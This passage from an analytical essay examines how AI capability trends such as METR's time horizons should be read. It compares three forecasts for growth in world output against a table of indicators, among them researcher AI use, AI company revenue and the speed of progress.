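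Ge and colleagues' broader explanation is harder to dismiss. They suggest that total capability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve. Larger models drove progress at first, and training in step-by-step reasoning took over when those gains began to fade. Total capability can look exponential for years as long as another technology arrives in time, but we can't tell from past horizons whether one will.

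The unit of measurement also affects the shape of the trend. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used METR's data to estimate how difficult each task was for AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose from two-minute to 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily for longer ones. Moving from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent speed of past progress may reflect how little difficulty rose across the shorter tasks.

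The same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another. If a quantity doubles every year, for example, its logarithm rises in a straight line. A time horizon also has no fixed relation to output, so even a clear hyperbola in METR's data would not show that GWP was about to grow hyperbolically.

### What would distinguish the forecasts

Three forecasts differ on these measures. In the first, GWP keeps growing by a few percent a year throughout the century. In the second, growth stays ordinary for a decade or more and accelerates only once machines can do nearly every task. In the third, growth leaves its usual range within ten years.

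| Measure | Steady growth | Delayed acceleration | Early acceleration | Latest observation | What it favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI use by researchers | Rises, then levels off | Keeps rising | Keeps rising quickly | About 170-fold increase per OpenAI researcher in seven months | None clearly, since all three allow a boom |
| Research tasks AI finishes alone | Stalls where tasks need judgment | Rises, but some kinds of task lag for years | Rises quickly for nearly all kinds | 23% to 46% at OpenAI; no useful test designs in METR's trial | Acceleration over steady growth, weakly; the uneven results fit a delay |
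| Speed of AI progress | Rises briefly, then falls back | Rises until computing or experiments limit it | Keeps rising | About twice the earlier rate at Anthropic | Acceleration over steady growth, moderately; says little about when |
| AI companies' revenue | Growth soon slows sharply | Growth slows while hard tasks remain | Stays fast until AI is a large part of the economy | 3.2-fold, 4.7-fold, then eightfold a year | Early acceleration, weakly |
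| Growth of world output | About 3% or less | About 3% for at least a decade | Clearly above its usual range within a decade | About 3% | Steady growth or a delay, weakly |
| Shape of METR's trend | Levels off | Exponential or uneven | Exponential or hyperbolic | Faster doublings, with no sign of leveling off | Either acceleration over steady growth, very weakly |
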